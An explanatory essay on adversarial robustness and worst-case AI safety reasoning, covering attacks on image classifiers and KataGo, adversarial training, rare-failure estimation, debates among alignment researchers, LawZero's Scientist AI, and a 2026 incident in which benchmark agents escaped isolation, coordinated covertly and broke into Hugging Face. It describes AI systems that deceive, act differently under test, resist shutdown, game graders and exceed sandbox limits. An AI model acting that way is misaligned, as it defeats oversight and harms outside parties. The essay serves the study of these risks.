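A tester can try thousands of random inputs without seeing a failure, even when nearly every one of them is close to an input that fails. This is easiest to show for image classifiers, because the distance between two images is precisely defined. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every value moves the point by about σ√150,528, or 388σ.

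Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to such noisy images. If a classifier fails on a fraction *μ* of the noisy versions of an image, and *μ* is less than one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy version to the nearest failure} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

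where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a failure rate of one in a million, the right-hand side is 4.75σ. At least half of the noisy images are therefore within 4.75σ of a failure, although the noise moved them about 82 times as far. The general form of the theorem implies that 99% of them are within 7.1σ.

The reason is easiest to see if the failures fill all the space on one side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and in any single direction the noise is typically only about σ. A random draw crosses a boundary 4.75σ away about once in a million times, because nearly all of its length lies in the 150,527 directions that don't affect whether it crosses. Someone who knows the right direction can cross by moving 4.75σ. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, because if the failures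 were arranged any other way at the same rate, the typical noisy image would be at least as close to one.

Making failures much rarer only slightly increases the maximum distance to the nearest one. At a failure rate of one in a million, the typical noisy image is at most 4.75σ from a failure, and at one in a billion the limit is 6.0σ. For the limit to reach 38.8σ, a tenth of the length of the noise, the rate would have to be around one in 10^329, which nobody could confirm by random testing.

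Earlier proofs of this kind mostly concerned simple artificial data. Ford and colleagues compared the theorem with five real classifiers. They searched for the nearest error around noisy images and found that the distances were already close to the theoretical limit. In one example, a classifier mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy versions of a picture. The noise moved the picture by about 31.4 units, but a deliberate search produced the same mistake at a distance of 0.189.

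Ford and colleagues also found that training against deliberate attacks made classifiers better at handling random noise, and that training on noise moved the nearest errors further away. The error rate in noise is therefore useful even to someone worried about an attacker, since any rate above zero implies that failures exist and limits how far away they can be. A measured rate of zero does not rule out nearby errors. The inequality gives no limit there because *Φ*^−1 has no finite value at zero, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a later result that nearby errors can exist even for classifiers that make no ordinary test errors.

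None of this measures how hard it is to *find* the right direction. The theorem is also about Gaussian noise and continuous inputs, so it does not apply directly to text or to actions in the world.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs are harder to attack because the attacker can change their inputs only by making legal moves. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against copies of itself, which removes many weaknesses because the copies exploit any mistakes they can.

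Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When planning a move, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the reply. The researchers could run the network on any position but did not use its weights. Because the attacker started from random play, it would have lost nearly every game against the full KataGo program, so they began with old, weak versions. They moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved, and later also let KataGo search further ahead.

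The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

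Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Examining 10 million positions per move helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games, and each move at that setting takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

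Both attackers lose to human amateurs and beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions that it misjudges. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

People could copy the ring attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs with the same attack. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

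From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without search. After further training against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games against it, even when the network used search. A developer who tested only against the original attacker might well have thought the problem was nearly solved.

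Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, as it stood in December 2023 and May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker again. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses. The table includes the earlier results, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for a wider audience, gives the December 2023 figures.

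| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense against the ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
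| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates also depend on how long each attacker trained, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean a safer program.

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring attack. Human players find the variants barely different and no harder to answer, but the defended programs responded to each one almost as if it were new. A reader of *Beyond the Board* suggested that some of them might have another cause, and KataGo's developer replied that two of those were still attacks on rings. Tseng and colleagues also found one new type, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

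The defenses did increase the compute needed for attacks. One attacker, which the team trained separately against the nine-round network using less than 5% of that network's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any *fixed* attack took little compute, and in the nine-round experiment the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how current versions of KataGo would do.

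### A filter for injuries in stories

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to reach very high reliability on a task with vaguer boundaries than Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), one language model continued a story by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block any sentence in which somebody got hurt. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through. The task was a harmless stand-in for situations where a single failure would be unacceptable.

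The team trained a first classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then had contractors attack it by writing passages containing injuries that it missed. A language model paraphrased those passages, and the contractors later used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team added the successful attacks to the training examples and trained a new classifier. They also made the classifiers so strict that each blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences.

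The test of the ordinary failure rate used 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one from an intermediate round missed three. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.26% with two misses and about 0.32% with three, so the test could not show whether the extra training made any difference.

Deliberate attacks showed that the final classifier was about twice as hard to break as the first, although its measured failure rate was the same. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure of the first classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes.

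At two misses in about 100,000 excerpts, someone reading at random would find one roughly every 50,000 excerpts. At ten seconds each, that is almost 140 hours of reading, while a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes. The comparison is rough, since the contractors could write passages that the story generator would seldom produce. Someone using the story generator without trying to break it might never see most of these failures.

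Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training improved robustness against attacks similar to those it had used, but did not eliminate failures. The remaining failures seemed milder. In one of the worst from a small sample, a woman jumps to her death, finds herself in the afterlife and sees her father there, which only implies that he has died too. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures than their contractors had, including direct injuries. The time needed to find a failure therefore depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. The researchers called the project exploratory and said future work would need, among other things, better ways to measure very low failure rates.

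### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Testers may search hard for a failure and find none, and users may later search harder or try something no tester thought of. A system might also behave well because it suspects a test. But even when testers find nothing, their procedure can still have a small chance of finding a failure, and that chance is a well-defined number. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a research programme for estimating the probability of a failure without having to produce an example. This may offer a way around the limits of both random testing and attack.

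Information about a network's internals might help estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be strong at the same time, and each is strong for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are strong at once is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. A random sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss such an event.

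But the estimate depends heavily on the features activating independently. If the same inputs activate all 20, the probability is one in 100, and the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^38. The Alignment Research Center tries to model such dependence by following an approximate distribution of activity through the network layer by layer. The approximations tend to fit typical behaviour and may miss a feature that matters only in rare catastrophes. The programme also needs an automatic detector with a reasonable chance of recognizing every type of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to build. The Center acknowledges that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, an older technique.

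In importance sampling, a researcher draws from a different distribution that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a particular failure 100 times as likely, each occurrence counts for one hundredth. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word or word fragment when its input came from a specified random distribution. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion samples to obtain the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

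One of Wu and Hilton's newer methods splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This type of method and importance sampling both beat ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, so it probably won't work where deliberate search can't find any. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the splitting approach because it might still work in those cases.

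In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited these methods and found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often produced no examples and so gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombines parts tended to overestimate because the parts are not independent. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

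Their own method estimates how often the model's internal activity gets part of the way to the rare output, then how often activity that has got that far gets further, and multiplies the results. Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety audit, the older method could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate. These experiments again used very small models.

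Angell and colleagues have applied importance sampling to larger models. They created altered versions of a model that were more likely to give harmful answers, and used them to estimate how often the original would do so. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. That probability is still far higher than one in a billion, and each estimate is for a single wording of a request. They found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

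A trustworthy estimate of a failure probability far below what testing can confirm would be useful even against an adversary. If the adversary could only pick the best of a million random draws, its chance of finding a failure with probability 10^−15 per draw would be at most one in a billion.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Another line of work starts from queries that have not yet caused a failure and asks how bad the worst of a much larger number would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions

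$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

for large *n*. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants *C* and *c* from the ten highest values in a small test set and then extend the curve.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability, *Q*, of at least one in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. The value of −ln *Q* at these thresholds falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with every further factor of ten in the number of queries, the highest elicitation probability should be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million. A developer could use this trend to anticipate problems at a scale of use that no test had covered.

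In one experiment, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely each query was to elicit specific harmful information from several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

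On average, the forecasts differed from the truth by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the figure of 72% within a factor of ten, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. A simpler method, which assumed a normal distribution of scores, was too low 72% of the time.

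Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, with 100,000 sets of background instructions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because estimating how often a model gives *any* harmful answer takes so many samples. Angell and colleagues built on this work by estimating that rate with fewer samples, which let them use extreme value theory to predict both the average and the worst risk on requests they hadn't tested.

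Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. A curve fitted to random draws doesn't account for queries that someone wrote because they work.

Deliberate search during testing deals with this better but has gaps of its own. As Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place or stopping at the first weakness it finds. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo found the passing trick but not the ring attack, which the researchers found only after blocking that trick and searching again.

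## When an AI system counts as an adversary

Researchers trained separate programs to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and those programs beat it. In the argument about AI, one system is both the attacker and the target, because it searches for failures in its own safeguards. It has a reason to do this only if such a failure serves its objective, which is premise 2 of the argument.

### Two kinds of search

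In training, stochastic gradient descent adjusts a neural network in small steps so that it scores better on examples. The finished system may then run its own search when it plans how to reach a goal. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people often confuse the dangers of these two processes, and said he had just done so himself.

Shlegeris imagines an AI with unintended goals and ten smart people who check its proposed actions for hidden dangers. He expects the AI to find something harmful that all ten miss. Suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that covers one harmful plan in 1,000. They would catch 99.9% of harmful plans picked at random, but an AI that knows the blind spot can choose a plan from it every time. Halving the blind spot would raise the catch rate for random plans to 99.95% but leave the AI's success rate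 at 100%.

Training doesn't work against people in this way, since a misaligned system that nobody trains can't search for anything. Shlegeris says that if half of the systems training might produce had the goals their makers intended, people would have a 50% chance of surviving, because training doesn't select for the bad half. If one possible outcome in 1,000 were misaligned, the risk of getting a misaligned system would be one in 1,000, and halving the share of bad outcomes would halve the risk.

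The chance of a disaster from a misaligned system is the product of two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{disaster}] = \Pr[\text{system is misaligned}] \times \Pr[\text{it finds and uses a failure} \mid \text{misaligned}] .$$

In the example, this is 1/1,000 times 1. Worst-case reasoning applies to the second factor, and ordinary reasoning about frequencies to the first.

Tests during training involve both factors. Suppose one trained system in ten is misaligned, and a test catches 90% of the misaligned ones and passes all the others. If developers discard every system that fails, only 1.1% of the remaining systems are misaligned. But if misaligned systems can recognize the test and behave well until it is over, the share stays at 10%. This is why Shlegeris thinks it achieves little to block only some of the ways a misaligned system could get through training.

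Training can also produce bad systems simply because they are common. Shlegeris interprets an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues this way. They claim that training has more paths to a deceptive system than to a robustly aligned one. Anyone who disputes this has to argue about how common each kind of system is, whereas anyone who doubts that a misaligned AI would defeat the ten reviewers has to argue that it isn't selecting for harmful plans or that no harmful plan is within its reach.

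People also make worst-case assumptions without believing them. A cryptographer assumes that somebody reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody does. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to *expect* things to go badly from when to *prepare* for it. An engineer can sensibly prepare for an AI system to be an adversary without claiming that it is one.

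### Malign and benign failures

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed in 2018 that worst-case requirements should cover only malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. He calls a failure benign if the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly or erratically. If an AI that manages a company's accounts enters nonsense when it meets an unfamiliar currency, the failure is benign, although the company may lose a lot of money. If it instead skilfully moves funds to an account of its own, the failure is malign.

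Christiano thinks benign failures could contribute to a catastrophe when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, and that an outside attacker could exploit them. But he thinks it is neither possible nor necessary to remove them all. Unlike benign failures, malign failures systematically favour some other goal over what people value, and they are dangerous even if nothing else goes wrong.

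He also thinks malign failures may be easier to rule out. They require intelligence, which a network develops only in parts that are active during training. A malign failure therefore has to use parts that were already active then, and someone inspecting the network might find those parts before they do any harm.

The line between an adversary and a system that makes ordinary mistakes is not always clear. Christiano considers a system that predicts what people want and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search works against what people want. The error is an ordinary mistake, but the strength of the search makes it dangerous.

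Christiano hopes to avoid this by building corrigible systems, which let people correct them, instead of systems that aim for ideal behaviour. This might separate the two kinds of failure more sharply, but he called the hope highly speculative.

### Loopholes without hostility

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI share his view that optimization can cause trouble without hostility. One colleague, Nate Soares, describes a program with a dozen small flaws that don't matter in ordinary use. An attacker may find all twelve and chain them together. An AI system that searches very widely may also reach situations its designers never pictured, because an objective is often maximized at an extreme.

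One of MIRI's examples is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximizes the number that arrives on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control this number and use it to reward the actions they liked. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. It would be following its definition, with no ill will towards its makers, but they could no longer use rewards to control it.

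Loopholes can also be harmless. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, suggested that a machine trying to compress its sensory data would take up science and art. But it could achieve far more compression by building a device that sends it an encrypted stream of zeros and then the key. The stream looks random until the key lets the machine compress it to almost nothing.

A loophole-seeking system can choose differently from a hostile one. Suppose each has a million plans available, and a thousand of them would cause harm. The hostile system needs only one of the thousand to work. The loophole-seeking system picks the plan with the highest score, so it causes harm only if that plan is one of the thousand. If harmful plans score like any others, the chance of that is one in 1,000. But if removing a safeguard raises the score, many of the highest-scoring plans will be harmful, and the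 loophole-seeking system may do as much damage as the hostile one.

MIRI's writers think it is hopeless to build defenses strong enough to stop an AI much smarter than its makers. Under their non-adversarial principle, a design has already failed if it brings the AI into conflict with its operators, for instance by letting it search for ways around its safeguards. They compare such a design to a toaster with a heating element to warm the bread and a small refrigerator to cool it.

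They also propose an omnipotence test, in which a designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows everything and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the result would be terrible, only ignorance or weakness makes the AI safe, and the designer should treat this as a bug. MIRI compares such an AI to space probe software that would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software instead of arguing that the planets won't line up during the mission.

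The omnipotence test is a worst-case requirement, but it covers every level of knowledge and power rather than every input. Nobody can run it as an experiment, and many people might fail it too. It is most useful for criticizing designs on paper, as with AIXI.

### Whether developers can avoid building an adversary

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that people need security against powerful adversarial optimizers, and that it is best never to build one. But he thinks developers can avoid building one, either by making systems that try to do what people want or by limiting how powerful their systems become. In that case, developers need very low failure rates, but not defenses that hold against a superintelligent attacker.

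Shah's example is a detector that developers use to spot adversarial behaviour in an AI system before the system becomes powerful. No strong adversary is working against the detector at that stage. A random miss could still let an adversary develop, and by then the mistake would be hard to correct, so the detector has to be very reliable. If it had one chance in 10,000 of missing a dangerous system, the chance of a miss over 100 such systems would be about 1%. That number would be a meaningful estimate of the risk, whether or not developers accepted it.

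Shah also doubts that useful systems will resemble AIXI. A system that pursued one explicitly written goal would keep breaking common-sense rules, so he expects that approach to fail long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Successful systems will have to learn such rules, and many will behave as if they are uncertain about their goals. An extreme outcome is good for only a few goals, so a system that isn't sure which goal is right has a reason to avoid it.

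Suppose a system considers ten goals equally likely. An extreme plan is worth 100 points under one of them and −50 under each of the other nine, while an ordinary plan is worth 10 under all ten. The extreme plan averages −35 points, so the system picks the ordinary one. This protection can fail if all ten goals leave out the same thing that matters, because the system can then destroy that thing even while quite uncertain about which goal is right. Shah would presumably answer that the most important constraints, such as that people don't want to die, are easy to learn.

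MIRI's side replies that avoiding adversarial optimizers is most of the problem. A system needs a lot of optimization to be useful, and developers can easily end up with more than they intended. Yudkowsky therefore wants an approach that still works if that happens. Shah agrees that this would be desirable if it took no extra work, but expects it to take much more time and effort, which developers may not have.

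Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly AI systems improve. Shah expects gradual progress, in which serious but nonfatal failures show designers what they overlooked. He said he would be much less optimistic if he came to believe in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky thinks capability may grow so fast, perhaps within a year, that designers have little time to learn from such failures.

### Whether learned values seek out their own loopholes

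Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks comparing AI training to computer security is misleading. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so Pope considers a method that produces good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

This is Shlegeris's point about training, and it is right about the first factor. Whether 99% is nearly good enough depends on the number of attempts and the damage from one failure. If each training run had a 1% chance of producing a system with bad values, 100 independent runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Pope accepts that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary. He denies only that this possibility means current work on values is already a contest with an adversary.

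Pope also argues that good values don't have to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make anyone act badly, but this doesn't show that all people have bad values. People try to avoid being tortured into betraying their morals, and an AI with good values might likewise steer away from situations that would corrupt it. His evidence was that users could trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but it didn't steer ordinary conversations towards such tricks.

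That evidence comes from a chatbot that mostly answered questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) cites more recent reports of models that deceived people, changed their behaviour when they detected a test, or resisted shutdown. These reports don't show that every trained system will seek out failures, but they make it harder to assume that trained systems won't.

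Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker, agrees with MIRI about one type of design but thinks other types can avoid the problem. In the flawed design, one part of the system proposes plans and another part grades them, and the system's only aim is a high grade. Turner expects a very capable system like this to find plans that fool the grader, whether the grader is supposed to reward making diamonds or petting dogs. Because he expects even these simple goals to fail, he blames the design rather than the difficulty of describing human values.

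He illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard. The first child cares about what his mother would *judge* to be hard work, and the second cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better marks to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he might find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that makes his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child could find the same pattern, but he has no reason to look for it, because drawing scribbles isn't hard work.

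The second child can still make mistakes when comparing plans. Turner accepts that anyone who picks the best-looking option tends to pick one they have overestimated, but says this does little harm when the options are few and ordinary. If estimates are equal parts true value and normal noise, as before, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 3.4. So MIRI's worry about stronger search also applies to the second child if he considers enough plans.

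A further difficulty is that training often uses a grader. Turner doesn't object to this, since the grades might instil a concern for the work itself, but he doesn't show that they will. And because the two children behave alike at first, a developer can't tell from a trained system's early behaviour which child it resembles.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most developed proposal for a capable system that would not become an adversary. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* blames the problems of current assistants partly on training them to please, which gives them a stake in the consequences of their outputs. The proposed system is built around a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no such stake. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares this indifference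 to that of the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is sleeping under the tree.

Bengio and colleagues want training to push the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior. These are the probabilities a reasoner would reach by starting from a broad range of hypotheses and reweighting them by how well they explain a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from claims. It might record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the Predictor would estimate how likely that claim is to be true. If somebody in the data expresses a desire for power, the Predictor has to explain why that person said so, and imitating the desire doesn't help it do that.

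The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers may still ask the Predictor to forecast those consequences during training. But they may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because a Predictor could do well on that check by making its forecasts come true.

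The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let *σ* be a relabelling that leaves the past alone and only exchanges futures that were equally probable before the Predictor saw any data. Let *σQ* be the Predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled one. A training objective *J* is consequence-invariant if, for every such *σ*,

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q).$$

An objective that gave extra credit for causing one of two equally probable futures would violate this, because swapping the two would change the credit.

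Bengio and colleagues illustrate the same property for a finished Predictor. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the forecasts are self-fulfilling: if the Predictor gives a 60% chance of a step right, that becomes the true chance. A Predictor that steered the counter towards 5 would give a step right more than a 50% chance at both 3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives 60% at 3 has to give 40% at −3, and therefore cannot steer towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer towards 0, because that treats both sides alike.

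The requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors. Consequence-invariance therefore removes a reason for training to produce a Predictor that steers the world, but one could still appear by accident.

### Why harm would take many errors

The second part of the safety argument concerns those accidents. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The argument covers harms that no single wrong answer would cause. For such a harm to occur, the Predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger many times, and in a coordinated way.

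In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would occur only if it approved 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of comparable Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say the figure only illustrates the scale and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

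The errors could easily share a cause. A Predictor that had mistakenly learned to treat gradual influence as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1% of comparable Predictors had learned the same mistake, at least 1% would be dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's estimates are sensitive to shared causes in the same way.

The safety theorem has the form

$$\Pr[\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}] \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

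A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands of nearly equal training loss, which measures a Predictor's distance from the posterior. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization. *C*_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share in any band. After training, the dangerous share in each band, and therefore overall, is at most *R*_shell times *C*_bad.

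This closely resembles the bound for a quantilizer, which multiplies a base failure rate by at most 1/*q*. If *R*_shell is one in a trillion and training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times more common within a band, the risk is at most one in a billion. If training could make dangerous Predictors a trillion times more common, the bound would be 100%. Unlike *q*, which an engineer can choose, *C*_bad can't be set directly.

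The argument depends on the assumption that coordinated errors start out rare and that training leaves them rare. Consequence-invariance supports the second half, because it means training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. For the first half, Bengio and colleagues argue that most ways of being wrong are unrelated to any particular harmful plan. They acknowledge that this rarity could break down if the harmful errors barely affected the training loss. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous Predictors could refute the assumption but not confirm it.

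The argument also holds only if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Even if each answer looks acceptable, the effects may accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01. If the effects of 1,000 such answers added up, the odds could rise by a factor of about 22,000, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 2%.

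If these assumptions hold, greater capability should make the system safer, because more computing power brings its answers closer to the honest posterior. Yao expects the opposite from systems with conflicting objectives. The theorem is also the kind of claim Shlegeris recommends making about training, since it concerns how common dangerous systems are and does not rule them out. But it depends on a design that researchers have not yet tested, and the procedure for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

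The theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. This matters because the near-term goal, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Even though the Predictor would have no hostile aim, a system whose objective conflicts with the guardrail may act as an adversary and search for harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly classifies as safe.

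### The guarantee each case calls for

A system can move between the following cases. For instance, a training error may produce a loophole-seeker, which may then begin to work against people who get in the way of a high score.

| Case | How the failure relates to the system's objective | What mainly decides the risk | Guarantee it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aim | The failure is the goal or a step towards it | Whether the system can find and bring about any failure | A worst-case guarantee over everything the system can find and do, or a limit on the chance of failure that holds in each of those situations |
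| Loophole-seeking | The failure may come with a high score | Whether failing options score best | A limit on the objective's error for every option within reach, or a limit on selection such as a quantilizer's |
| Indifferent error | The failure doesn't help the system | How often failing situations arise, and how much damage they do | An average-case guarantee for the real conditions of use, but a worst-case one if an outside attacker can choose the situation |
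| Aligned system | The failure works against the objective | How likely it is that training really produced an aligned system, and how often such a system makes honest mistakes | Average-case guarantees for both, at rates low enough for the stakes |

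## Evidence from recent AI systems, and what good behaviour can prove

AI systems from 2025 and 2026 have repeatedly searched for flaws when a flaw would help them finish a task. In the best-documented cases, they seem to have been looking for loopholes to get a high score, and nobody has shown that harm was their goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It left out the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to see what the models could do without them.

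Some agents got past the isolation, found one another and set up a shared message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

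Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. An agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face would have had no reason to wait for an impossible task. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, which leaves it less time to find a message board. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned longer were more likely to take part.

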